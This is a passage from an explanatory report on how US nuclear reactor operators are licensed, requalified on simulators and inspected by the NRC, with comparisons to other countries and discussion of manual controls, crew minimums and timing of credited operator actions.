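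Candidates who fail can apply again after two months, and a third time six months after the second denial. After that, they must wait two years before each new attempt. Each time, the company has to describe the candidate's additional training. A candidate who passed either the written examination or the operating test can ask the NRC to be excused from repeating that part.

### Who writes the test, and how it stays secret

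NRC examiners and contractors used to write every initial examination. Since 1999, companies have been able to write the examinations for their own candidates. They may also supervise and grade the written part. The NRC has kept control mainly over the content and the operating test. It supplies the outline for the written examination, reviews the draft questions and tasks, and must approve them before use. A company can ask the NRC to write the examination instead, and the NRC can insist on doing so.

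Reviewers score the company's draft operating test. Scheetz and colleagues give an example in which reviewers find 4 of 15 walk-through tasks and 3 of 33 scenario events unsatisfactory. The total is 7 of 48 items, or 14.6%, which is within the 20% that the NRC normally tolerates before it judges a draft unacceptable, but the company must still fix the unsatisfactory items.

An employer that tests its own trainees has a conflict of interest, because it has paid for their training and needs them on shift. The NRC's *Operator Licensing Program Feedback* (2025), a collection of answers to companies' questions, acknowledges that the agency identified weaknesses in independence, security and public perception when it designed the current process. The agency's main remedy is to separate the people who know the test from the people who teach the candidates. Anyone who will see detailed examination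 content must first sign a security agreement. After that, they can't coach the candidates, sign off their practical training or give them technical feedback.

This can tie up experienced instructors, and companies have complained that it forces them to employ too many people. They have also asked to use the same tasks on consecutive days if candidates promise not to discuss them. The NRC refused, because avoiding reuse is the most effective protection against leaks. It also advises companies to consider putting the papers in a locked cabinet if the locked examination room has removable ceiling tiles and will be empty overnight, since someone could climb over the wall.

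The NRC doesn't expect companies to defend the examination against deliberate hacking, and the standards no longer restrict the reuse of questions from training quizzes or the last two licensing examinations. Both leave some room for abuse. But Part 55 considers a test compromised if any activity, intentional or not, affected its fair and consistent running, or would have if nobody had caught it. The NRC can then cancel or change the examination, void the results, or reconsider licenses it has already granted.

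The NRC has each regional office prepare at least one complete examination a year so that its examiners remain able to write them. People who only review others' work may lose the ability to do it themselves, and the whole licensing system tries to solve this problem on a larger scale.

### What the license allows

A license is issued to one person and can't be transferred. It covers only the plant and controls named in it, so an operator licensed at a plant in Ohio can't use that license to work a shift at one in Texas. The NRC can waive parts of the examination for someone with extensive recent experience at a comparable plant, but that person still has to learn the new plant's procedures.

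The license expires after six years, or sooner if the operator leaves the company or the company decides the operator no longer needs it. Renewal depends on the operator's health and past conduct, whether the company still needs the operator, and whether the operator has passed requalification. Operators must report a felony conviction within 30 days and take part in drug and alcohol testing. The NRC can suspend or revoke a license for a false statement, a willful violation, drug use, or any conduct it considers a hazard to safe operation. Some violations can also lead to fines or criminal charges.

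An individual license gives operators a legal duty separate from their duty to their employer. A supervisor who wants to keep a struggling plant running can't change the terms of an operator's license, and an operator who goes along with a violation risks losing the license. This should make it easier to refuse a bad order. The protection is limited, though, because the license ends if the company dismisses the operator.

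These terms may soon change because the NRC proposed revising its reactor rules in September 2026. According to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026), the revisions would add flexibility for licensing control-room staff.

### Who authorizes operators elsewhere

Canada's regulator, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, also certifies control room operators and shift supervisors individually, with certificates that last five years. But the companies prepare, conduct and grade the certification examinations, including the simulator tests. The regulator sets the rules for these examinations and inspects the companies' compliance. In both Canada and the United States, the government must approve each operator, but in the United States a government examiner also watches the candidate work before that approval.

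In Britain, the operating company appoints "duly authorised persons" to control and supervise work that could affect safety. The Office for Nuclear Regulation checks the company's system for training and appointing them. It doesn't normally license individuals, but it can notify the company that someone is unfit for the role, and the company must then remove them. Électricité de France, which runs all of France's power reactors, trains and authorizes its own operators, and the national regulator inspects how it does so.

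South Korea's licensing system is closer to that of the United States. The Nuclear Safety and Security Commission issues personal licenses to reactor operators and senior reactor operators, and the Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety, a public technical body, runs the examinations.

The American and Korean systems give the strongest protection against an employer who lowers the standard to fill a shift, but they need government examiners and a schedule that suits both the regulator and the company. The NRC says its budget can't support enough examiners for every peak in demand, so companies sometimes have to move an examination by a few weeks. Canada avoids most of that work but relies more on companies to grade honestly. The British and French systems let a company authorize someone as soon as it is satisfied, and let the regulator concentrate on the quality of the whole program, but no outsider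 necessarily tests the person at the controls.

No good evidence shows that one of these arrangements produces safer operators. Serious accidents are too rare to compare countries by, and the countries differ in their reactors, companies and training. The operators at Three Mile Island held individual NRC licenses. At South Korea's Hanbit 1 reactor in May 2019, a worker without a license moved the control rods during a test, and power rose to about 18%, above the 5% limit. The plant kept the reactor running for almost 12 hours before shutting it down. A licensed supervisor should have been directing the work. Individual licensing didn't prevent either event, but neither event shows that company authorization would have done better.

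Regulators could get more useful evidence by having company and government examiners grade recordings of the same simulator tests without seeing each other's scores. If company examiners consistently passed people the government examiners failed, the extra cost of independent testing would be easier to justify.

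## Requalification: recurring simulator tests and how the simulator is kept faithful

An operator's license lasts six years, but the operator has to keep passing tests throughout. The company that runs the plant writes, gives and grades nearly all of these tests. Until 1994, every operator also had to pass a requalification examination that the NRC conducted at some point during the six years. The NRC then dropped that requirement and now mostly inspects the companies' programs.

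### The two-year cycle

Section 55.59 of Part 55 sets out the cycle. In the text in force on August 6, 2026, as published in the eCFR's *Title 10*, it has four main steps:

1. The company runs a training program that the NRC has approved and that lasts no more than 24 months. When one program ends, the next must promptly begin, so operators are always enrolled in one.
2. Each operator takes an operating test every year.
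3. During each program, each operator also takes a comprehensive written examination, which samples the same subjects as the initial one.
4. If an operator fails, the NRC may require more training, and proof that the operator has completed it, before that person returns to licensed work.

In practice, the company takes the operator off shift, retrains them and tests them again, and NRC inspectors later check that it did.

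The NRC interprets an "annual" operating test as one given at least once every calendar year, according to its instructions to inspectors, *Licensed Operator Requalification Program and Licensed Operator Performance* (2024). A company could therefore test a crew in January of one year and December of the next, almost two years apart. Companies typically give one operating test near the middle of the 24-month program and another near the end, along with the written examination. Part 53, the newer licensing framework, requires a complete requalification examination at least every 24 months, according to the eCFR.

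Between tests, crews rotate through classroom and simulator training, at many plants for about one week in every five or six. Part 55 lists 27 maneuvers and failures for them to practice. They practice 12 of these every year, including startups, shutdowns, and losses of coolant, feedwater and electrical power. They practice the other 15, such as a stuck control rod or a broken steam pipe, every two years. The loss-of-coolant training must cover how primary water behaves at its boiling point, which the Three Mile Island operators had never learned. Senior operators get credit for directing these exercises as well as for performing them.

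A company doesn't have to follow this list if the NRC has approved a program built on the systems approach to training. The company then chooses topics based on its own analysis of the job, so it can spend more time on whatever its crews do badly.

### Staying active

An operator who passes every test can still lose the right to work a shift by working too few of them. Section 55.53 requires at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts per calendar quarter, or four hours per quarter at research reactors and other non-power reactors. The requirement matters most to managers, instructors and engineers who hold licenses but normally work elsewhere. Five 12-hour shifts a quarter is 240 hours a year, roughly an eighth of a full-time job.

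Someone who falls short keeps the license but can't use it. To return, the operator must work at least 40 hours under the direction of a licensed person, in the position they will fill. Those hours must include a complete tour of the plant and all the required shift turnovers. The company must also certify that the operator's qualifications are current, including requalification.

The requirement is 40 hours whether the operator has been away for four months or four years. That seems lenient after the longer absence, when the operator may find new equipment, procedures and colleagues. Requalification partly makes up for this, since operators with inactive licenses still have to train and take the tests.

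Standing watch and training on the simulator maintain different abilities. An operator who spends sixty hours in a control room at steady power gets little practice with emergencies but learns which pumps are out for repair, which gauge has been drifting, and how the rest of the crew works.

### One scenario from start to finish

The annual operating test has individual and crew parts. In the individual part, each operator performs at least five short tasks, including two in the simulator or control room and two out in the plant. In at least 40% of these tasks, the usual method doesn't work and the operator has to find another. In the crew part, each operator participates in at least two simulator scenarios.

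The NRC instructions require a scenario to include at least five malfunctions, one of them after the crew has started the emergency procedures. It must also include at least one major accident, two critical tasks, and one event that makes the crew consult the technical specifications, the part of the license that limits how long the plant may run with equipment out of service.

The scenario below, set at a Westinghouse plant, is invented but meets those minimums. The time limits are illustrative, because each company derives its own from its plant's analysis and procedures.

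| Time | What the instructors do | What the crew should do |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Set the simulator to full power, with one emergency feedwater pump out for repair | Read the logs, check the panels and take over the shift |
| 5 minutes | Make a pressure sensor fail high, so that the control system opens the pressurizer's sprays and the real pressure falls | Close the sprays by hand, follow the procedure for a failed instrument, and check the technical specifications |
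| 20 minutes | Jam the automatic control of a feedwater valve | Hold the steam generator's water level by hand |
| 35 minutes | Open a leak in the primary circuit and block the automatic scram | **Critical task:** scram the reactor by hand within one minute of the missed signal |
| 37 minutes | Keep the emergency injection pumps from starting when their signal arrives | **Critical task:** start at least one pump within five minutes |
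| About 45 minutes | Let the primary water come close to boiling | **Critical task:** stop the main coolant pumps within five minutes, then continue with the procedure for a loss of coolant |

The early faults affect what happens later. The broken pressure sensor still reads high when the leak begins, so an operator who relies on it will think the primary circuit is fine. The reactor operator may also be busy with the feedwater valve when the scram fails.

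Running the coolant pumps during a leak can push more water out through the hole. If the pumps then stop late, there may be too little water left to cover the core. At Three Mile Island, the core was uncovered after the crew stopped the pumps. Stopping them early, while emergency injection is working, avoids this problem.

Evaluators from the company's training department grade the crew and each person separately. They record who noticed each fault, who acted and when, and compare this with the standards written into the scenario. If the reactor operator overlooks the failed scram and the supervisor orders a manual one after 40 seconds, the crew has met the limit, but the reactor operator has made a serious error and could still fail individually. If nobody starts an injection pump in time, the crew would normally fail, even if most members had worked well.

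A crew that fails retrains and takes at least two new scenarios. If an individual fails during a crew scenario, the NRC sometimes accepts a retest on one or more short tasks instead. This is easier to arrange than assembling a whole crew, but is a weaker check on someone whose problem was communication or keeping track of several events at once.

### Why examiners make the automation fail

Because the injection pumps don't start in this scenario, an evaluator can easily tell an operator who checked them from one who glanced at the panel and assumed they were running. If the automatic scram and the pumps had worked, the crew's first job would have been to confirm it, and the evaluator would have had trouble telling the two operators apart.

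These failures are rare, but they do happen. In February 1983, both trip breakers at the Salem 1 reactor in New Jersey failed to open on an automatic signal, and an operator shut the reactor down by hand about half a minute later. An operator who has only seen automatic scrams work may take longer than that to accept that one has failed.

Simulated automation failures also give crews practice with the manual controls. A crew can know that a pump has a hand switch and still lose time finding it, or discover that they must first reset another signal.

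If automatic systems fail in most test scenarios, as they do in this one, operators could become too ready to step in. At Three Mile Island, the right response was to leave the injection pumps running. Crews therefore also need scenarios in which the equipment works, the readings look wrong and the correct procedure is to wait.

### Do crews learn the test?

One objection to this testing is that crews get good at the test and not necessarily at running a damaged reactor. Part of the problem is that a plant tests its crews over several weeks, so operators who have finished can tell those who haven't what was on the test.

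The NRC bans reusing material in initial examinations but not in requalification, where a test may repeat material from earlier weeks if the repeats make up less than half of it. At most two of five individual tasks can be repeats, and at most 14 of 30 questions in a written examination. If an operator knew the answers to all 14, the examination would be much easier, but they would still need to get 10 of the other 16 right (about 63%) to pass, assuming the same 80% pass mark as in the initial examination.

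Companies have other defenses:

- During a test week, they keep people who have finished an item away from those who haven't taken it yet.
- They control access to the simulator and to the test papers.
- Operators who help write, check or give a test can't have the same items in their own.
- The tests have to differ from year to year.
- In a retest, the company must change every scenario event enough that the crew has to respond differently.

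These measures work fairly well against leaks but do much less to make the tests unpredictable. An experienced crew knows that a test scenario will start with small faults and build up to a major accident, and that an automatic system will probably fail during it. The crew arrives rested and alert, whereas an operator on a quiet night shift has no warning that an accident is coming.

The NRC's checklist makes this harder to fix, because it requires at least five malfunctions per scenario and each missing one is a flaw. A company therefore can't easily use the annual test to see whether operators would notice a single subtle fault after an uneventful hour. It can run such a session as ordinary training, where the minimums don't apply, and that would probably be a better way to find out how attentive its crews are.

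Some of what looks like learning the test is the intended result of training. A crew that has rehearsed a broken steam pipe many times should respond faster to a real one. Rehearsal helps less when an accident resembles none of the scenarios. In that case, the main protection is the symptom-based emergency procedures.

### What makes a simulator acceptable

All of these results depend on how closely the simulator behaves like the plant. Section 55.46, in FindLaw's copy, requires a plant-referenced simulator to respond as the plant would, both to the operators' actions and to normal and accident conditions. The simulator must be able to run each of the 27 listed events that applies to the plant, even if the company bases its training program on something other than that list.

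The simulator's core model has to be up to date when license applicants practice on it, because each refueling changes the mix of fresh and used fuel, which changes how strongly the reactor responds to control rods and boron. An applicant who practiced on a model of an old core could learn slightly wrong habits.

Companies have to test the simulator for as long as they use it. Part 55 defines this "performance testing" as a comparison with the "actual or predicted" performance of the real plant. For ordinary events, engineers can use data from the plant. After a real turbine shutdown, they can set the simulator to the same starting conditions, shut down its turbine, and overlay the two sets of pressure and temperature curves. If the simulated pressure falls too slowly, they log the difference, correct the model and run the test again. The company must keep the results for four years, or until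 newer ones replace them, and show the NRC any failures it hasn't yet fixed.

The technical details come from ANSI/ANS-3.5, an industry standard published by the American Nuclear Society. Its 1985 edition allowed the simulator's most important readings to differ from the plant's by up to 2% at steady power, and less important ones by up to 10%. Such tight limits would be hard to justify for accidents and other rapid changes, because there is often no exact reference to compare with. For these, the standard instead requires that readings move in the expected direction and obey the laws of physics, and that alarms and automatic actions occur when they would at the plant.

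Under the 1985 edition, companies tested the model of each plant system separately and sent the NRC schedules and reports every four years. The 1998 edition moved to scenario-based testing, in which engineers check the simulator by running the kinds of scenarios crews will face. The NRC allowed this in its 2001 rule. According to the Federal Register, the NRC also stopped requiring the reports, which its staff had found to be of minimal value.

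Scenario-based testing concentrates on the conditions in which crews are expected to use the simulator. But crews sometimes make choices that the scenario's writers didn't expect, which can take the model into conditions that nobody has tested. Evaluators then have to decide whether a strange result comes from the crew's mistake or a software error.

The plant also keeps changing, and under the 1998 edition of the standard, a company has up to 24 months to copy a relevant modification to its simulator, or less if training requires it. Until then, operators may practice on a panel that no longer matches the one they work at. If a simulator doesn't behave as the plant would, the NRC can stop the company from using it for operating tests and requalification. PolicyRisk's *NRC Updates Guide for Nuclear Plant Operator Training Simulators* describes a 2026 draft of new NRC guidance that would endorse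 the standard's 2018 edition, with comments due by May 15.

### Where fidelity ends

Simulators are most accurate for events that happen often. Plants have plenty of records of scrams and load changes, but nobody has deliberately broken a main coolant pipe at a full-size power reactor. Researchers have reproduced such accidents in smaller experimental facilities and used the results to build computer codes. Engineers then compare the training simulator with the predictions of those codes. If the simulator and the codes share a wrong assumption, they will agree and the comparison won't reveal the error.

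The rule covers only conditions "to which the simulator has been designed to respond," so a simulator can meet the requirement without being able to reproduce something its designers never considered. Part 55's list now covers the gap in the Three Mile Island crew's simulator, but an unforeseen event can be added to the list only after it has happened.

Severe core damage is harder to simulate. Most training simulators assume that the fuel rods keep their shape. Once fuel melts and moves, the equations for water flowing past intact rods no longer apply. The standard requires some way of alerting the instructor when a session goes beyond the models or what is known about the plant's behavior. Some simulators can run a separate severe-accident code from that point, but the leading codes disagree about details of how a core melts. For the worst accidents, plants rely more on discussion exercises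 and written guidelines, which let people practice decisions but don't realistically simulate how the plant would respond.

Work outside the control room is also hard to reproduce. When a crew sends someone to open a valve, an instructor usually answers the phone and changes the valve's position in the software. In a real accident, a worker may have to climb to the valve in the dark, wearing protective clothing, and may find that it won't turn. Instructors can add a delay, but they have to guess how long it should be.

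### How the NRC checks the companies

The NRC inspects these programs partly through the resident inspectors at each plant. Under the 2024 instructions, inspectors at most sites watched licensed operators four times a year in the real control room and four times a year in training or tests. The agency budgeted 16 hours a year for each. An examiner from the regional office also collected the test results.

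A fuller inspection took place every two years, with at least two inspectors, a week on site and about 96 hours allotted. The team watched an operating test and reviewed at least one written examination, ten individual tasks and four scenarios. It asked for the simulator's list of known faults and checked how the company was correcting them. It also reviewed the training and watchstanding records of one complete crew.

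The inspectors also had to judge the company's graders. They watched the same scenarios and tasks as the graders and checked whether they agreed with each of the graders' pass or fail decisions. This is close to having company and government examiners grade the same performance, though the inspectors saw only a sample and knew which decisions they were checking.

The inspectors also checked whether the company had changed its courses after operators made significant mistakes in the plant. Their sample had to include at least one problem for which the company had decided against more training. After the NRC dropped its separate examination on generic fundamentals, it added guidance for inspectors to watch for operators who were weak in reactor theory or thermodynamics.

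The NRC calculates two failure rates for each plant, one for individuals and one for crews. If either is above 20%, the NRC records a "performance deficiency," though usually not a violation. A rate of 50% or more can lead to a wider inspection of the company's training. The crew rate changes in large steps because plants have few crews. At a plant with six crews, one failure puts the rate at 17%, and a second raises it to 33%, which is over the 20% threshold. If the NRC loses confidence in a company's testing altogether, it can give the examinations itself.

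These are thresholds, not typical results. The NRC doesn't appear to publish a national failure rate for requalification, and its reports on individual plants usually mention that inspectors reviewed the rates but omit the figures. Outsiders can't tell how often licensed crews fail, or whether some companies fail far fewer people than others. Even a very low rate would be hard to interpret, since it could come from good training or lenient grading. But a plant whose crews never failed, year after year, would be worth examining.

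### The 2026 cut in inspections

The NRC is now reducing these checks. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) proposed cutting routine inspection at a typical two-reactor site by 38%, from 2,018 hours a year to 1,245. King is the NRC's executive director for operations, its most senior staff member. The commissioners approved the staff's revisions on March 25 but changed some other parts of the package (Herrera, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). The NRC's index of inspection procedures lists a new edition of the requalification instructions, dated May 1, 2026.

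King's proposal would end the separate control room observations and halve the number of training and test observations. The 2024 budget was about 82 hours a year, with the two-yearly inspection averaged over both years, and those two changes alone would save about 24 of them. During the two-yearly inspection, inspectors would also watch less of the operating test and review less examination material, fewer medical records and less of the simulator's testing. A resident inspector could replace one of the two team members for work that doesn't need an examiner's training.

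The case for the cut is that inspectors were finding few problems. King reported that inspection and operating data had not revealed performance issues in requalification, and that resident inspectors also see operators at work during their other inspections. Plants in general have also improved. Events that could have led toward a serious accident fell by about 60% between 2000 and 2024, and scrams since 2020 have occurred at roughly half the rate of the early 2000s.

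The argument is fairly convincing for the control room observations, if resident inspectors keep watching. It's weaker for the simulator and the examinations. Fewer scrams mean operators get less experience of real ones, so they depend more on the simulator to stay capable, and errors in it matter more. Problems with the simulator or the examinations also don't show up in the plant's operating record until a crew has to use what it learned. INPO still reviews training programs, but confidentially.

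King acknowledged some of this. The proposal's listed drawbacks include slower detection of early signs of declining performance and the possibility that people will take cuts in areas such as operator requalification to mean that the NRC considers those areas less important.

In a related change, new screening criteria may make problems less visible to the public. Under them, an issue generally has to have had an actual effect, such as disabling a safety system, before inspectors document it as a finding. A poorly written test or an inaccurate simulator may have no such effect for years. Companies must still correct violations below this threshold, but fewer of these violations will appear in published reports. How far the change applies to requalification will depend on the separate criteria the NRC uses to rate requalification findings.

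The staff plan to review the effects of the new program by December 2028, but further changes could come sooner and with less public notice. The law firm Morgan Lewis' analysis, *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process*, explains that the staff can now revise the inspection program without a vote by the commissioners, unless a majority of commissioners decides that a change is a matter of policy.

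## Manual controls, minimum crews and the time allowed for human action

US rules require operators to pass tests, and also specify what manual equipment a plant must have and the smallest crew that may run it. Before a safety analysis can rely on a crew action, the company must show that the crew would have time to take it.

### Starting safety systems by hand

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers wrote the main standard for this equipment, IEEE 603. According to the eCFR text of June 2026, the 1991 edition is mandatory for applications filed since May 13, 1999. Most US plants are older and may follow an earlier standard, IEEE 279, which also requires that operators be able to start protective systems manually.

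Under IEEE 603, operators must be able to start every automatic protective action by hand from the control room. They should need only a few switch movements, and the signal should pass through as little equipment as possible, because a manual button that sent its signal through the automatic logic would fail whenever the logic failed. If designers leave a protective action entirely to people, they have to justify the choice and provide the displays and controls for it. The crew also needs controls to keep the plant safe after the automatic actions have finished.

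At Salem 1 in 1983, the manual scram worked because it used a mechanism that the automatic one did not. The automatic signal cut power to a coil that should have released each trip breaker, but the release mechanism stuck. The operator's switch also energized a second coil, which opened the breakers. Afterward, the NRC had plants of this type connect the automatic signal to the second coil too. This made the automatic scram more reliable but gave the two kinds of scram more parts in common.

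If the breakers won't open at all, the crew can cut the rods' power supply at another point, drive the rods in with their motors, or inject boric acid. The NRC's General Design Criteria, its basic design rules for water-cooled reactors, require two independent systems that control the chain reaction on different principles. One must use control rods, and in a pressurized water reactor the other uses boron.

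### Shutting down from outside the control room

General Design Criterion 19 requires a control room from which people can run the reactor safely in normal conditions and keep it safe in an accident. The room has to stay habitable, which requires shielding and filtered air. The limit on each person's radiation dose over the whole accident has long been 5 rem, the same as the normal annual limit for a US nuclear worker.

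A fire or toxic gas could still force the crew out of the control room. Criterion 19 therefore requires equipment elsewhere in the plant for a prompt hot shutdown, in which the chain reaction has stopped but the primary water is still hot. The crew must also be able to use this equipment to reach cold shutdown later, with the water below about 200°F, by following suitable procedures.

Many plants have a remote shutdown panel for when the crew has to leave the control room. The crew scrams the reactor before leaving if they can. They then use transfer switches to disconnect the control room's wiring, so that a fire there can't start or stop the equipment they are using. From the panel they can feed the steam generators, release steam and add water to the primary circuit, while equipment operators set other valves by hand.

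A second panel is of little use if it depends on the same cables as the first. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and started a fire that damaged more than 1,600 cables near the control room. The crew could stay at their panels, but many of their switches and gauges no longer worked. The NRC's later fire rules require plants to protect at least one set of shutdown equipment from any single fire.

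The remote panel has fewer displays than the control room, and crews practice there much less. It's a fallback for cooling the reactor, and nobody should expect a crew to handle a complicated accident from it.

Power Magazine reports that the licensing overhaul the NRC proposed in July 2026 would let applicants justify departures from these criteria within the license application instead of filing separate exemption requests. This seems reasonable for a reactor that could cool itself for days, but the protection would depend more on how well the NRC judged each case.

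### When every channel runs the same software

A digital protection system usually runs the same software in all its redundant channels. Redundancy protects well against a bad sensor but does little against a programming error, because every channel would fail on the same input. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

Suppose each of four channels has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing when needed, and any two can scram the reactor, so the scram fails only if at least three channels fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of this is about 4 in a billion. But if 1% of each channel's failures come from a fault that disables all four, the chance rises to about 1 in 100,000, roughly 2,500 times higher. Adding a fifth identical channel would barely reduce that chance.

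The NRC has had a policy on such faults since 1993. The current version, which Veil (2023), in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, sent to the agency's reactor staff, has four points:

1. The applicant assesses whether the whole plant could cope with a common fault in the proposed digital system.
2. The applicant analyzes each such fault, using realistic calculations of what would happen, estimates of risk, or both.
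3. The applicant shows that the fault can reasonably be prevented or mitigated, or that it adds little risk. Failing that, the plant needs a "diverse means," such as a different system that is unlikely to have the same fault.
4. The main control room has displays and manual controls that are independent of the suspect software, so that people can monitor and start the critical safety functions.

The last point covers displays as well as controls because a software fault could freeze the readings or make them wrong. An operator with a working pump switch and a false water level reading would be in much the same position as the crew at Three Mile Island. The manual controls also let operators start the whole system, so they don't have to line up each pump and valve separately while the automation is down.

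Under a 1993 decision that Veil notes is still in effect, these controls don't have to be hardwired. They can use a second digital system if it is different enough from the first. Direct wiring is easier to check, while a digital backup can show the crew more and may fit better into a modern control room. But it is hard to prove that the two systems are different enough. In the 1980s the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people write the same program separately. Some of the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors had been unrelated.

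The 2023 revision began with a request from the NRC's executive director for operations. In *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, Dorman (2022) asked the commissioners to let applicants use risk estimates to decide how much backup a plant needs, even if that meant no separate automatic backup. The old policy required applicants to provide a diverse means of performing any safety function that a common fault could disable. The NRC's independent advisory committee on reactor safety found the new approach reasonable, provided that the rest of the 1993 policy still applied. The commissioners approved the proposal with edits on May 25, 2023.

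The NRC's commissioners kept the requirement for independent displays and manual controls, but an applicant may now propose an alternative if the design is about as safe. The policy also covers equipment that plants do not formally class as safety-related. Someone commenting on the review guidance asked for a limit to safety-related equipment, but the NRC staff refused because the commissioners had written "digital I&C system" (instrumentation and control) without any such limit.

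The argument for the revision is that backup systems cost money, add complexity and sometimes start equipment by mistake. If a second system guards against a failure that would do little harm, the plant may be better off without it. That argument depends on how likely the software is to fail, which is the least certain number in the calculation. A software error can go unnoticed for years until an unusual combination of readings triggers it. Idaho National Laboratory has studied digital reliability for the NRC using operating experience, and its report still describes common-cause failures as difficult to assess. Manual controls are useful here because they don't depend on that estimate being correct.

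### Who may touch the controls

Section 50.54 of the federal regulations makes staffing a condition of a plant's license. Only licensed operators and supervised trainees may manipulate the controls. Workers may use other equipment that can change the reactor's power, such as a large steam valve, only with the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls.

Someone with a license must be at the controls of each fueled reactor at all times, even when it is shut down. A senior operator must also be in the control room unless the reactor is in cold shutdown or refueling. A senior operator must directly supervise any movement of fuel in the core and may have no other duties while doing so.

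The NRC published the rule that set the minimum crew numbers on July 11, 1983, in response to the Three Mile Island accident. Each entry in this table gives the number of senior operators first and reactor operators second. A reactor counts as operating unless it is in cold shutdown or refueling.

| Reactors operating | 1 reactor, 1 control room | 2 reactors, 1 control room | 2 reactors, 2 control rooms | 3 reactors, 2 control rooms | 3 reactors, 3 control rooms |
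|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 + 1 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 3 | 1 + 3 |
| One | 2 + 2 | 2 + 3 | 2 + 3 | 2 + 4 | 2 + 4 |
| Two | – | 2 + 3 | 3 + 4 | 3 + 5* | 3 + 5 |
| Three | – | – | – | 3 + 5 | 4 + 6 |

*2 + 4 if the two operating reactors share a control room.

One running reactor needs four licensed people, and two running from the same control room need only five. The two reactors share supervisors and a spare reactor operator, so an event affecting both, such as an earthquake, would leave fewer people for each. These numbers don't include the equipment operators or, unless a senior operator fills both roles, the shift technical advisor. Plants' technical specifications typically allow a crew to be one person short for up to two hours if somebody falls ill and the company is looking for a replacement.

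The table takes no account of a reactor's size, its level of automation or how quickly an accident would develop. *Control Room Staffing for Small Reactors*, from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, points out that the table also stops at two reactors per control room. Some of the institute's members want to run more than two from one room, and they need an exemption or a different set of rules to do so.

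### Breaking the license to protect the public

A license can't cover every accident, so section 50.54 lets a company depart from it in an emergency. The action must be reasonable and immediately needed to protect public health and safety. The company can depart from the license only if no action that follows it and gives adequate or equivalent protection is "immediately apparent." A licensed senior operator must approve the departure before anyone carries it out.

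Suppose the technical specifications limit how fast a crew may cool the reactor, because rapid cooling stresses the steel vessel. The core is losing water, the high-pressure pumps have failed, and the remaining pumps can inject water only after the pressure drops. Fast cooling would lower the pressure. If the senior operator can see no permitted way to get water into the core in time, they may approve cooling faster than the limit.

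The words "immediately apparent" let the senior operator act on what is known at the time, without having to prove that no better option existed. If an engineer finds a lawful alternative a week later, that doesn't show the operator broke the rule. The company must still tell the NRC promptly, normally within an hour, so someone outside the company soon sees the decision.

The power to make such a departure formally belongs to the company, but the company can't use it without a senior operator's approval, so an unlicensed executive can't authorize a departure alone. This is one of the few places where the law gives a person on shift a veto over their employer during an accident. The newer Part 53 also lets a "generally licensed reactor operator" approve such a departure, according to the eCFR. The NRC doesn't individually license operators in this new category.

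A separate provision lets a company depart from its license in a national security emergency to meet objectives that the national command authority has designated through the NRC. Its stated conditions do not include protecting the public.

### How a safety analysis accepts a human action

Engineers automate the actions that must happen fastest. A scram may have to happen within a few seconds, and no regulator would accept a plan that relied on an operator to notice the problem and press a button in that time. Operators can take slower actions. If a safety analysis relies on one of these to limit an accident, it is called a credited operator action. One example is finding and isolating the steam generator with a broken tube.

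To credit an action, analysts compare two times:

**Time available > time to detect + time to diagnose + time to decide + time to act + margin**

Analysts use physics to calculate the time available, which runs from the first clear alarm until the plant crosses a safety limit. To find the time required, they break the job into steps, estimate each one, and then have crews carry out the job on a simulator. NRC review guidance for credited manual actions calls for this kind of simulator validation and for a program that keeps the result valid as procedures and equipment change. It also calls for closer review when the margin between the two times is small, for example less than 30 minutes.

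The time estimate for a manual action should include delays that are easy to forget, such as finding the right page of the procedure, waiting for a supervisor who is on the telephone, or putting on protective clothing to work outside the control room. It should also allow for slower crews, since about half of all crews will take longer than the average one.

Accidental boron dilution is a fairly simple example. A reactor is in cold shutdown with its primary circuit partly drained for maintenance, and a valve error sends unborated water into the circuit. The numbers below are illustrative.

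The circuit holds 30,000 gallons, and clean water enters at 150 gallons a minute while the same amount of mixed water leaves. Each minute, the circuit therefore loses about 0.5% of the boron it still has. If the water mixes completely, the time for the concentration to fall from C₁ to C₂ is:

**t = (volume ÷ flow) × ln(C₁ ÷ C₂)**

The water starts with 1,500 parts per million (ppm) of boron, and the chain reaction could sustain itself at 1,200 ppm. The first warning comes from detectors that count neutrons. In a shut-down reactor, the count is roughly inversely proportional to how far the core is from a self-sustaining reaction. The count therefore doubles when half of the 300 ppm margin is gone, which sets off an alarm.

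| Time since dilution began | Boron | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 1,500 ppm | Clean water starts to enter |
| 21 minutes | 1,350 ppm | The neutron count has doubled and the alarm sounds |
| 34 minutes | 1,265 ppm | The slowest crew stops the flow |
| 45 minutes | 1,200 ppm | The chain reaction could sustain itself |

After the alarm, the crew has 200 × ln(1,350 ÷ 1,200) minutes, or just under 24. On the simulator, the slowest crew takes 1 minute to notice the alarm, 7 to work out the cause, 2 to decide what to do and 3 to close the valve. The total is 13 minutes, which leaves a margin of about 10 and a half. The 24 minutes also satisfies the NRC's review guidance, under which there should be at least 15 minutes between the alarm and the loss of the shutdown margin in this condition. During refueling there should be at least 30, so this plant would fall short. Many plants avoid the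 problem by locking the clean water valves shut before refueling.

Small design choices greatly change how much time the crew has. If the alarm sounded only when the count had tripled, the crew would have 16 minutes, and the slowest crew would finish with 3 minutes to spare. Limiting the flow to 75 gallons a minute would double the time available to 47 minutes. Training might take two or three minutes off the crew's response, so a smaller pump or a restriction in the pipe would improve safety more here than a much better crew would.

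The calculation also assumes that the alarm works. If the alarm shares software with the system that controls the dilution, one fault could start the event and hide it. Operators might then learn of the event too late to use the time the calculation allows, which is another reason for independent displays.

Regulators differ on how soon after an accident begins a design may rely on operators. German designers follow a 30-minute rule, under which automatic systems must handle an accident for the first half hour, and British guidance uses a similar period. The US NRC has more often judged particular actions on the evidence for them. A fixed rule is simpler, and it protects crews from optimistic estimates of how quickly they can act. But it can also lead designers to automate a task that operators would have done well in 20 minutes, and the extra automation introduces failures of its own.

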